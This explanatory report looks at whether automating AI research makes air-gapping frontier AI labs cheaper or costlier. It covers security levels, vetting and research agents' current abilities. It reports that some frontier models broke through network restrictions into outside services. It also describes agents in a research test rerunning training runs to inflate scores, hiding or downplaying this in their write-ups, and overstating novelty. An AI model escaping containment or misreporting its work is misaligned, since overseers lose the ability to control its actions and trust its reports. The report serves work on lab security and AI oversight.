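# How AI automation of research changes the cost of isolating frontier AI development

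## Isolation, automated research and the two opposing claims

Frontier AI development means building AI models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. The companies that do it (labs, for short) hold assets that foreign governments and competitors would like to steal, and some labs now run AI systems that can break into other people's computers. An air gap, the absence of any network link between a group of computers and outside networks, guards against both theft and break-ins by these systems. Armies and intelligence agencies have long used air gaps. Air gaps also slow down the people working behind them, which is the usual argument against asking AI labs to adopt them.

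The argument assumes that people do the research. AI systems are taking over more of it, and they don't have to commute or get security clearances. But they need software, documentation and data from outside, and people have to monitor them. Automation could therefore reduce or increase the burden of an air gap, and people who have considered the question disagree about which it will do.

### What a lab has to protect

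Developers build frontier models from computing power, data and algorithms. They train a model on an enormous dataset, train it further to make it more useful, and then look for ways to run it cheaply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if the trend continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

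The money spent on developing a frontier model produces its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model works. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, focuses on them because whoever copies the weights has the model. A thief who has them can skip the training run, the dataset and the years of algorithmic work, but still needs enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The defender's one natural advantage is that frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice and block.

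The know-how behind a model has no such protection. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, point out that a valuable training technique may fit into a few sentences, and that it lives in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Stolen weights let a rival run one model. A stolen technique can improve every model the rival trains afterwards, provided the rival has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop over the following few years, compares the two kinds of theft by the data a spy would have to move each month: about two terabytes for weights and one kilobyte for secrets. (Dean calls this a difference of around a million times. The figures make it two billion.)

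Much of the daily work at a lab is a loop in which a researcher picks an experiment, writes the code, runs it on the lab's chips, reads the result and picks the next experiment. The research cycle is the time from choosing an experiment to having a result that guides the next one. A research agent is an AI system that carries out this loop itself, planning, writing code and running experiments over many steps with little human input. It consists of a model and the software that gives the model tools (its "scaffolding"). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from three US government agencies, uses much the same definition and adds that one system may contain many sub-agents.

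### Keeping thieves out and keeping models in

An attacker on the internet can probe any machine connected to it. An air gap removes that connection, so data crosses only when somebody carries it. An isolated lab can occupy several buildings in several cities, as long as none of them has a link to the outside. A bribed employee can still walk out with a drive, a supplier can deliver tampered hardware, and a skilled spy can read from a distance the signals that electronic equipment gives off. Plans for isolated labs therefore add guards, background checks and shielded rooms, which account for a good part of the expense.

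The older reason for isolation is theft, and the newer one is that a model might act outside the limits its operators set. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its frontier models had autonomously broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and it later raised the number of compromised services to four. The models had got past network restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports the view of security experts that ordinary restrictions may no longer contain the models with the strongest hacking abilities, and that labs may have to test these models in fully closed environments. NIST, NSA and CISA call such events "control incidents", meaning cases in which an agent takes significant actions against its operator's policies or controls although neither the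 operator nor any attacker told it to. They advise, among other things, checking and strengthening containment before putting agents back into use.

Containing models requires much less isolation than protecting secrets from spies. A lab that wants only to contain its models can isolate the machines on which agents act and leave its staff online. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on model development, describes such an arrangement. The cluster that runs code written by models during tests has no outgoing network access and no route to the developer's internal systems. Training runs on a separate cluster, also isolated from the internet, while data preparation and internal tools run on the developer's main cloud provider. A lab guarding against spies must also protect staff computers and conversations, because they contain secrets too. This protection treats the agents as trusted workers,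 while containment treats them as a possible threat.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) class a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect most defences against states to work against it too. However, their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned models, so any cost of supervising the AI agents is additional to the cost of meeting the draft's requirements.

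### RAND's five security levels

"SL5" stands for Security Level 5, the top of a scale that RAND introduced in 2024. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker a system should be able to stop. The budgets and team sizes below come from Dean's restatement of RAND's attacker categories.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Up to $1,000, several days |
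| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Up to $10,000, several weeks |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million, several months, about 10 people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by state agencies | Up to $10 million, about a year, about 100 people |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people |

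SL5 is the only level that includes a completely isolated network. RAND exempted models in production from this isolation because customers have to be able to reach them, so the full burden would fall on training, research and the lab's internal use of its own models. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that SL5 was not yet achievable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' parallel scale for secrets introduces air-gapped networks one level earlier, at level 4.

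Experts disagree about whether the top security levels are worth having. Some of RAND's 32 interviewees thought SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They disagreed most about the measures that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture, and their estimates of that harm varied widely. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong security was needed and would be very costly, but they disagreed about whether the need justified the cost.

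### The layout of an SL5 network

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, has specified the top level in enough detail for an engineer to start building it. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026, after consulting security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The design has an outer and an inner zone.

The outer zone is the SL5 Network, an air-gapped network on which the lab develops, trains and internally uses its models. It may connect several sites, including city offices, through encrypted lines. Each line passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic. Every machine on the network is in a hardened room with continuous walls, shielding against radio leakage, no wireless equipment, and no windows unless safety codes require them.

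The inner zones are the Weight Enclaves, where the weights of the most sensitive models stay. All work that needs direct access to the weights happens there: training, running and adjusting the models, and studying their internal workings. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that has been tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers cannot write code interactively inside it. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave. At a limit of one megabit per second, for example, a two-terabyte set of weights would take about six months to get out, even if nobody noticed the theft, but a kilobyte of algorithmic secrets would take less than a hundredth of a second. The limit therefore doesn't protect such secrets, which is one reason the air gap has to enclose the whole research network and not just the enclaves.

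This design accounts for research agents from the start. One of its main intended users is a lab that is close to fully automating its research. The authors reason that at this stage a frontier model's value comes increasingly from doing research inside the lab and less from serving customers, which gives hostile states a strong motive to steal or sabotage it. Experiments designed by a model run in a confined environment on the outer network, where code may run before it has passed full human review. The authors also suggest that a powerful model inside an enclave could send out only a high-level plan for less capable models outside to carry out. This would save bandwidth at the boundary but leave the detailed work to weaker models.

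All of this is still a plan. The standard is meant to keep SL5 achievable in 2028 or 2029, and the Task Force wants labs to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. According to *Guy*, MATS's profile of a Task Force engineer, the group is now prototyping mock SL5 datacentres in coordination with frontier labs. In its public statement of purpose, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Task Force concedes that on the default path labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

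### What isolation costs human researchers

The most visible burden of isolation is that people have to work on site. At level 4 of the scale for secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow remote work only from approved fixed locations, and at level 5 they allow none. Staff must leave phones, personal laptops and smartwatches outside the secure area, and guards may search people on the way out. At the top level, the lab may restrict travel and require some staff to live on or beside the site.

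People also have to pass vetting, which takes time and turns some of them away. The top level limits the most sensitive secrets to staff with clearance from a single country, or an equivalent check, and the SL5 draft has its own five-tier vetting scheme. Losing candidates would hurt frontier AI more than most other industries. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers worldwide and describes their skills as rare. A lab will struggle to replace good candidates who are excluded by a citizenship rule or don't want to live next to a datacentre.

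Researchers in an isolated environment have no web access. They cannot look up an error message, install a public software package or open a new paper unless someone has already brought a copy in, and the SL5 draft requires such material to be held in a staging area for screening first. From level 4 upwards, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also rule out AI coding assistants that send data to another company.

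Isolation slows data transfers that would take seconds on an ordinary network. To move data between a lab's most sensitive compartments, the top level requires two people, a written record, checks on the storage device before and after the transfer, and a further check on the receiving system. Bulk transfers between SL5 enclaves also travel on encrypted physical media, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge may rule out training one model across several sites. The compartments also hinder research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and at the top level nobody may work in two sensitive compartments at once.

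Some of these measures hinder research more than others. Guards and locked doors hardly delay an experiment. Work would slow much more if a researcher who wanted to do anything unusual with the weights had to wait for a second person, picked at random, to read all the code and commands. Each unusual experiment would then take up two people's time and could not start until both were free. Cutting the internet connection to both the datacentre and the office has a similar effect, because it hampers every task.

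Isolation is also easier for a lab that starts early, because it can deal with the irritations one at a time. Software developers have worked for years on air-gapped military networks and found it irritating but feasible. A lab that starts early might let people work from home for now while it tries out a small secure office near where they live, whereas one that isolates itself in an emergency will forbid home working.

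The costs of commuting, vetting, housing and travel rules grow with the number of people who need access. The costs of missing documentation, code review and slow transfers grow with the number of experiments. Automation should reduce the number of people and increase the number of experiments, and people disagree about its effect largely because some look at the first change and others at the second.

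### Two claims about automation

Dean follows a fictional leading American company through 2027 to forecast when it could protect its algorithmic secrets from a top-priority foreign operation. The main obstacle is the company's staff, because anyone who knows the important ideas can leak them, and in a large enough group at least one person probably will. Once AI systems do most of the research, far fewer humans need to know those ideas. Dean writes that research automation "allows frontier companies to heavily silo their staff", and in the scenario, the number of people with privileged access falls from around 2,000 to about 100. It then becomes practical to relocate the remaining researchers and put them behind an air gap, and the company reaches the top level of secrecy in 2028.

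This forecast, from April 2025, is about secrecy and assumes very fast automation. Restrictions on 100 people are probably less of a burden than restrictions on 2,000, but that does not mean research behind the gap would keep up its speed. The 100 would be supervising a large workforce of agents, whose needs do not shrink with the human headcount.

The opposite claim, which has come up in informal online debate about lab security, is that automation makes isolation more disruptive as AI tools improve, because more of a developer's output depends on them. An air gap in 2015 deprived a programmer of web search, while today it could also take away the AI systems that write much of the programmer's code.

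People who make this argument allow one exception, for frontier labs, which can install their own models inside the isolated network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, so a lab's isolated staff may even have better models than its competitors' customers do. How much this helps depends on how much of the productivity gain comes from the lab's own models rather than other companies' products. If staff rely on an outside firm's coding editor, the lab has to persuade that firm to supply a version that runs inside the network, then find the computing power and engineers to run it. With ten such products, the company may decide that isolation takes too much effort.

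Both sides could be right about the part they describe, so comparing their claims requires a common measure. One such measure is the slowdown factor, which is the length of a research cycle in an isolated lab divided by its length in a connected lab, where researchers and agents can reach the internet while they work. A factor of 1 means that isolation adds no time. If a cycle takes ten days in the connected lab and twelve in the isolated one, the factor is 1.2, and the isolated lab finishes five experiments in the time its rival finishes six. If the argument from tools is right, the factor should rise as AI improves, except perhaps where a lab can supply its own tools. Dean's argument suggests that the factor will fall, but only if the human restrictions lengthened the cycle. There is little direct evidence, and the closest thing to a measurement dates from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic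 cut live internet access for some of their work.

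## How much AI research agents do today

An isolated lab has to bring inside the people whose work agents cannot yet do, so the cost of isolation depends on which parts of the research still need people. A research project has roughly six steps: choosing a question, reading earlier work, writing code, running experiments, interpreting the results, and deciding which findings to scale up in more expensive training runs. At the end of 2026, agents can write most of the code and run long series of experiments unaided. They are weaker at choosing questions, interpreting results and deciding what to scale up.

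These steps correspond loosely to two jobs at frontier labs. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes both jobs in its account of a July 2025 workshop of lab staff, officials, academics and forecasters at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Research engineers write code, monitor experiments, fix bugs and build datasets. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing power. The paper also ranks the work by how hard it looks to automate. Engineering looks easiest, followed by running experiments, then coming up with ideas, and finally setting the direction of a whole research programme.

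Agents have improved fastest at engineering, largely because a computer can check the results. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics but poorly where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original data showed this length doubling every four months.

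### What the labs report

The best-known figures on automation inside a lab come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which the company's in-house institute published in June 2026. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, now writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its codebase (Fortune, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, then began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. It rose faster in 2026, when models began to work on their own for longer. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

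In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated how much AI research and development AI itself performs, which is closer to what an isolated lab needs to know. Campbell (2026) reported the result for Engadget in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The word "leads" suggests that the 26% figure leaves out work in which Claude wrote the code but a person was in charge, which would explain why it is so much lower than 80%.

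OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much its staff use the models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model of July 2026, throughout the development cycle, and that model output per researcher more than doubled with it. Sol also post-trained (further trained) a smaller model, Luna, from a brief prompt. OpenAI said this saved its researchers multiple weeks, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that the models' 81-page safety document, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), does not mention it. In the system card, OpenAI judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

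### Why the share of code is not the share of research

A lab can hand all of its coding to AI and still have to wait for the other steps. Suppose that writing code takes half of a researcher's time and that AI makes it eight times as fast. The coding then takes a sixteenth of the original project time and the other work still takes half, so the researcher finishes in about 56% of the time, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, research would go only twice as fast. In general, by Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

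The eightfold rise in code is still informative. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers what would happen if each piece of research needed a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work. If coding took half the time at the start, speeding up coding alone could at most double the output of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests either that AI is speeding up the other work too or that engineers are writing a lot of code they would not have bothered with before. One commenter on Kwa's post describes the second possibility from experience: faster coding makes it possible to test more product ideas, but good ideas turn up about as often as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions behind the calculation.

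In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR also tried to measure AI's effect on research as a whole, using access to internal data and staff that Anthropic provided. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

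A doubling of progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) estimates that increase from METR's figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If better methods alone caused the doubling, they must be arriving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because each improvement takes more work to find than the last, and calls the result very uncertain. Anthropic's staff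 informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

If Cotra is roughly right, people at Anthropic already depend on agents for most of what they get done. An isolated lab can't infer from this which steps agents could complete without human help. Two tests published in 2026 addressed this directly by giving agents whole research problems.

### Matching a human training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing baseline, which meant coming up with ideas, implementing them, analysing the results and trying again.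 The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Neither had seen the SDPO paper.

Epoch scored each agent by how much of SDPO's improvement over the baseline its method achieved. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35%, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and left out gains that came from luck, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

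The agents' write-ups made the results look better than they were. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its reruns at all. The write-ups also overstated how new the methods were. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves, which Owen and Bye say reduces the value of using AI for research. A lab in the same position would need people who can understand the raw results.

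Newer models did better, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out after Epoch had built the test, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reconstructing SDPO, which it did not mention in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Epoch also reran Fable 5 and gave it the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result. Coming up with the idea was therefore only part of the difficulty, because agents that had access to it still had trouble making it work.

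The test covers a single method, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. The test was also demanding, because most human researchers with the same computing power would probably not match a successful published method either.

### Answering unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more freedom. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables differs from the data it was trained on. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper then reviewed the agent's work as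 they would a conference submission.

Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent framework. It had $3,000 to spend on model use, a separate budget for GPUs, and six days, including a one-day extension. It also had full access to a virtual machine and the open web, and could ask other AI systems to review its drafts.

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed large literatures, ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks, and produced finished papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, an agent found and fixed the fault. People had to repair one bug in OpenClaw and supply passwords and accounts. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed researchers beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

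The original authors nonetheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own. But the agents then tested good ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the first results were poor, and presented weak negative findings as substantial. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims rather than rethinking the research.

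The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the model or framework probably does not explain them. Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much of frontier development consists of open-ended questions like these rather than improving a known score.

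The difference matters because agents do much better when they have a fixed measure of success. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect in which agents beat a human baseline at training a small language model quickly. Prime Intellect has since extended the experiment to 18 models, with runs of up to eight days. However, it doubts that the methods the agents find would necessarily work in real model training. If most of a lab's progress comes from many small improvements of this kind, agents could do more of its research than the two rejected papers suggest.

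Neither test shows how much agents depend on the internet, because nobody ran the same agents on the same task with and without it. Epoch's agents worked without it and Kirgis and colleagues' agents worked with it, but the tasks and models also differed.

### How far agents do each step

The table combines the labs' figures with the results of the two tests.

| Step | What agents do at the end of 2026 | What people still do |
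|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Suggest hypotheses close to those that experts start from | Set goals and judge which questions are worth the effort |
| Reading | Search and summarise large literatures | Judge whether an idea is new and important |
| Writing code | Write most of it, including more than 80% at Anthropic | Direct the work and review it |
| Running experiments | Launch, monitor and repair hundreds of runs | Supply budgets and accounts, and fix faults in the agents' own software |
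| Interpreting results | Calculate statistics and find some of their own errors | Check claims against the raw results and decide what they show |
| Deciding what to scale up | Pursue improvements to a fixed score | Decide which findings deserve large amounts of computing power |

Labs and outside evaluators give different impressions of how well agents choose questions. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Maker's Code*, a third-party summary of the June post, reports that Anthropic had a second Claude model compare next steps proposed by the researcher and the AI. It preferred the AI's in a meaningful share of cases. However, a Claude model may prefer suggestions that resemble its own, and choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project.

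The Decoder reports that Anthropic also claims people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. This is hard to reconcile with Claude leading 26% of the work three months later, unless the count includes a great many small decisions.

METR's results are less favourable to the agents. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update from November, reports tests of publicly available models on work relevant to AI research. Some tasks depended on judgement. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring, so it is a fair test of the scientist's side of the job. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

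The newest models still fall short on ordinary work at a research organisation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Labs have unreleased models that may do better.

There is less evidence about decisions to scale up, and it comes from small projects. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, the agent working on personas quickly used more computing power to confirm a negative finding across several larger models. A later comparison with a rival method overturned the main claim of the agent's paper. The mistake wasted some hours on rented chips. The same mistake with a frontier training run could waste hundreds of millions of dollars, which is a good reason for a lab to keep people in charge of these decisions even after agents have become fairly good at them.

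### How far automation could go

The division of labour in the table may not last long. Most participants in the CSET workshop who had strong views on this expected either rapid progress towards nearly complete automation or slower progress that would level off with people still doing important parts of the work. Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement to different ideas of how research works.

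People who expect rapid progress think of AI as a multiplier on productivity. In their view, AI takes over a growing share of the work, which produces better AI, which takes over still more, until human involvement falls towards zero. The same process could stall if improvements became too hard to find. Research would then be highly automated, but the models would stop getting much better.

Others think that Amdahl's law will continue to apply. They expect agents to automate coding and experiments but not, for example, the planning of whole research programmes, so that progress depends on how fast people can do what is left. A related view is that whenever agents take over one task, researchers discover that further progress needs something else that agents can't do. An isolated lab can plan for a stable group of staff if the remaining tasks stay the same, but if new tasks keep appearing,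 it will repeatedly need people with skills that nobody inside has, each of whom will have to be vetted.

New evidence may not settle the matter, because both camps can explain away results they did not expect. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. This could be a sign of limited general intelligence or of a fault in the surrounding software that developers would soon fix. The 2026 results allow the same two readings. Someone who expects a plateau can point out that agents fail on tasks where software cannot check the answer, and that faster coding only brings a lab to this obstacle sooner. Those who expect full automation can reply that both tests used models their developers have already replaced.

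At least some of the surprises so far have pointed to faster automation. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's central estimate of about 2. Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and nearly fully automates it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work already done, which is what the two camps disagree about. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

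### The people an isolated lab still needs

For now, an isolated lab would have to bring inside the air gap the people who choose research questions and decide how to spend its computing power. They need to see unpublished results to do this well, and their decisions are among the secrets the air gap protects. The lab would also need researchers who know each subject well enough to check the agents' claims. The Epoch test suggests that reading summaries is not enough for this, since the write-ups left out or played down the reruns that had inflated the scores.

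A smaller group of engineers would look after the agents. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, this meant fixing a bug, providing some accounts and passwords, and making a few changes to the instructions over six days. These jobs are minor, but an agent without a password it needs may stop work until somebody provides it, so at least one person who can do so has to be on the inside network whenever agents are running.

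## Fewer people to vet, more agents to supervise

An isolated lab has to house, vet and guard everyone who works on its inside network. If agents let it do the same research with a twentieth of the people, some of these costs fall to a twentieth and others barely change. The lab also has to pay to supervise the agents.

### Which staff costs fall with headcount

Travel and housing costs fall almost in proportion to the number of staff, because the lab pays them per person. Relocating 100 researchers to a site beside a datacentre costs about a twentieth as much as relocating 2,000, and may cost even less, since a small town can take in 100 households without much new building. But a researcher who spends an hour a day getting to a secure building still loses that hour however few colleagues there are, and the hour matters more once the researcher is directing a hundred agents.

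Secure offices also get cheaper, but by less, because a smaller staff needs fewer desks but much of the expense is in the building itself. Thiergart and colleagues require interlocking doors at every entrance, soundproof walls, a separately filtered power supply and motion sensors. Where staff leave sensitive material out in the open, guards have to respond to an alarm within five minutes. A building for 50 people needs about as many guards overnight as a building for 500. The cost of securing the datacentre could rise, because it depends on the number of chips, and a lab that replaces people with agents will want more chips.

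The SL5 draft gives enough detail to estimate how much less vetting a smaller staff would need. It sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for people with custody of the weights. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, and at the top two levels the lab also interviews the person and their references. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. With 2,000 people at the highest level, it would carry out about 1,850 screenings a year, or 35 a week, compared with fewer than two a week for 100 people. In either case, it would still need a team of security, legal and personnel staff to handle suspected insiders.

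Private companies may not be able to vet people well enough, however few they employ. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and leave open whether SL5 needs the government's help. One obstacle is the law in California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an employer there that pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written consent and let the candidate request a copy of the report. A specialist in economic espionage told a Senate committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they might have to show their findings to the person they suspect.

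A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers a way round this. It directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, including through vetting. The government could then keep the sensitive findings and send the lab only a recommendation. Vetting might be slow, though. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a report on bringing AI specialists into government during a crisis, warns that federal hiring typically takes months when days matter. Vetting a lab's employees is a different process, but if it is similarly slow, a lab would much rather submit 100 names than 2,000.

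The loss of people who refuse the conditions, or fail to meet them, is harder to estimate. Just Security cites a CSET finding that, as of July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A citizenship rule would exclude a smaller share, because the figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, but it would still exclude many. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls 18 days later.

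Automation reduces the number of refusals a lab has to deal with but makes each one more damaging. A lab with 2,000 jobs to fill needs a large share of a scarce profession, so a rule that excluded half the candidates would leave many of those jobs empty. A lab that needs only 100 people could find them among 2,000 existing staff if one in twenty accepted the conditions of isolation. But those 100 must include the people who choose the research questions and can tell a sound result from an inflated one. If the person who understands a subject best won't move or is excluded by nationality, 99 willing colleagues won't help much.

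### Who may enter a secure area

Every machine on the SL5 Network is in a secure area, and so is every desk from which staff can reach the network. Only people with SenL-5 clearance may enter these areas unescorted. Anyone else, including SenL-4 staff and visiting suppliers, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the lab must log what they do. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

The draft reserves SenL-5 for custodians of the weights, but it also requires SenL-5 for any researcher who sits at a terminal without an escort, even one who never touches the weights. A lab would have to give its most demanding clearance to all its researchers or have its most trusted people spend their time escorting those without it. Clearing 100 researchers at this level seems feasible, but clearing 2,000 might not be, so a smaller staff helps most with this requirement.

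The two-person rule gets harder to follow as the staff shrinks. In an office of 2,000 people, someone else is nearly always around. If 100 people work across several sites, a researcher who wants to stay late may have to persuade a colleague to stay too. Keeping two people in one area day and night takes 336 hours of staff time a week, or 8.4 full-time jobs of 40 hours. Three such areas would take about 25 people, a quarter of the staff. They could still do their normal work during those hours, but many of them would have to work nights and weekends.

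Automating research also does little to reduce the number of technicians, who have to enter secure areas to fix chips and cooling systems. The entry rule applies to technicians and cleaners even if they know nothing about AI, and with good reason. Dean suggested in 2025 that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get important secrets out of a leading American lab. An isolated lab will therefore have to clear or escort more people than just those who know its secrets, but Dean's forecast of staff cuts counts only that group.

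### The forecast of 100 insiders

Dean counts employees with "privileged access", meaning those allowed to see more than a tenth of the company's most useful 20 kilobytes (a few pages of text) of sensitive information from the past 30 days. Dean estimates that the leading American company had about 1,000 such employees in 2024 and forecasts about 2,000 through 2026. The forecast falls to 200 in 2027, as AI takes over most of the research, and to around 100 by the end of that year. Some of the others lose their jobs and the rest lose only their access to the secrets, so the company's total staff shrinks by less than the number with access.

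The cuts are meant to reduce the chance that someone on the staff is a spy. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of privileged employees are leaking secrets to a foreign state, based loosely on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project, and that the rate peaks at 1% in 2026. The table shows what these rates imply for each staff size, assuming each person is equally and independently likely to be a spy.

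| People with privileged access | Expected spies at 0.5% | Chance of at least one | Expected spies at 1% | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 20 | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 1 | 63% | 2 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 39% | 1 | 63% |

Cutting the staff to 100 removes most of the spies but leaves a good chance that one remains. Dean defines the top level of secrecy as a 95% chance of stopping a top-priority state operation, and thinks a single spy would make that almost impossible. At the 1% rate, the company would have to shrink to five people to bring the chance of a spy below 5%. The forecast therefore also depends on other measures. In it, the last spy happens to lose access in the cut from 200 to 100, and the company then spends another three to six months on relocation, air-gapping and, above all, surveillance by superhuman AI. The remaining 100 would work under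 much stricter conditions than the 2,000 did, so the cost per person would rise.

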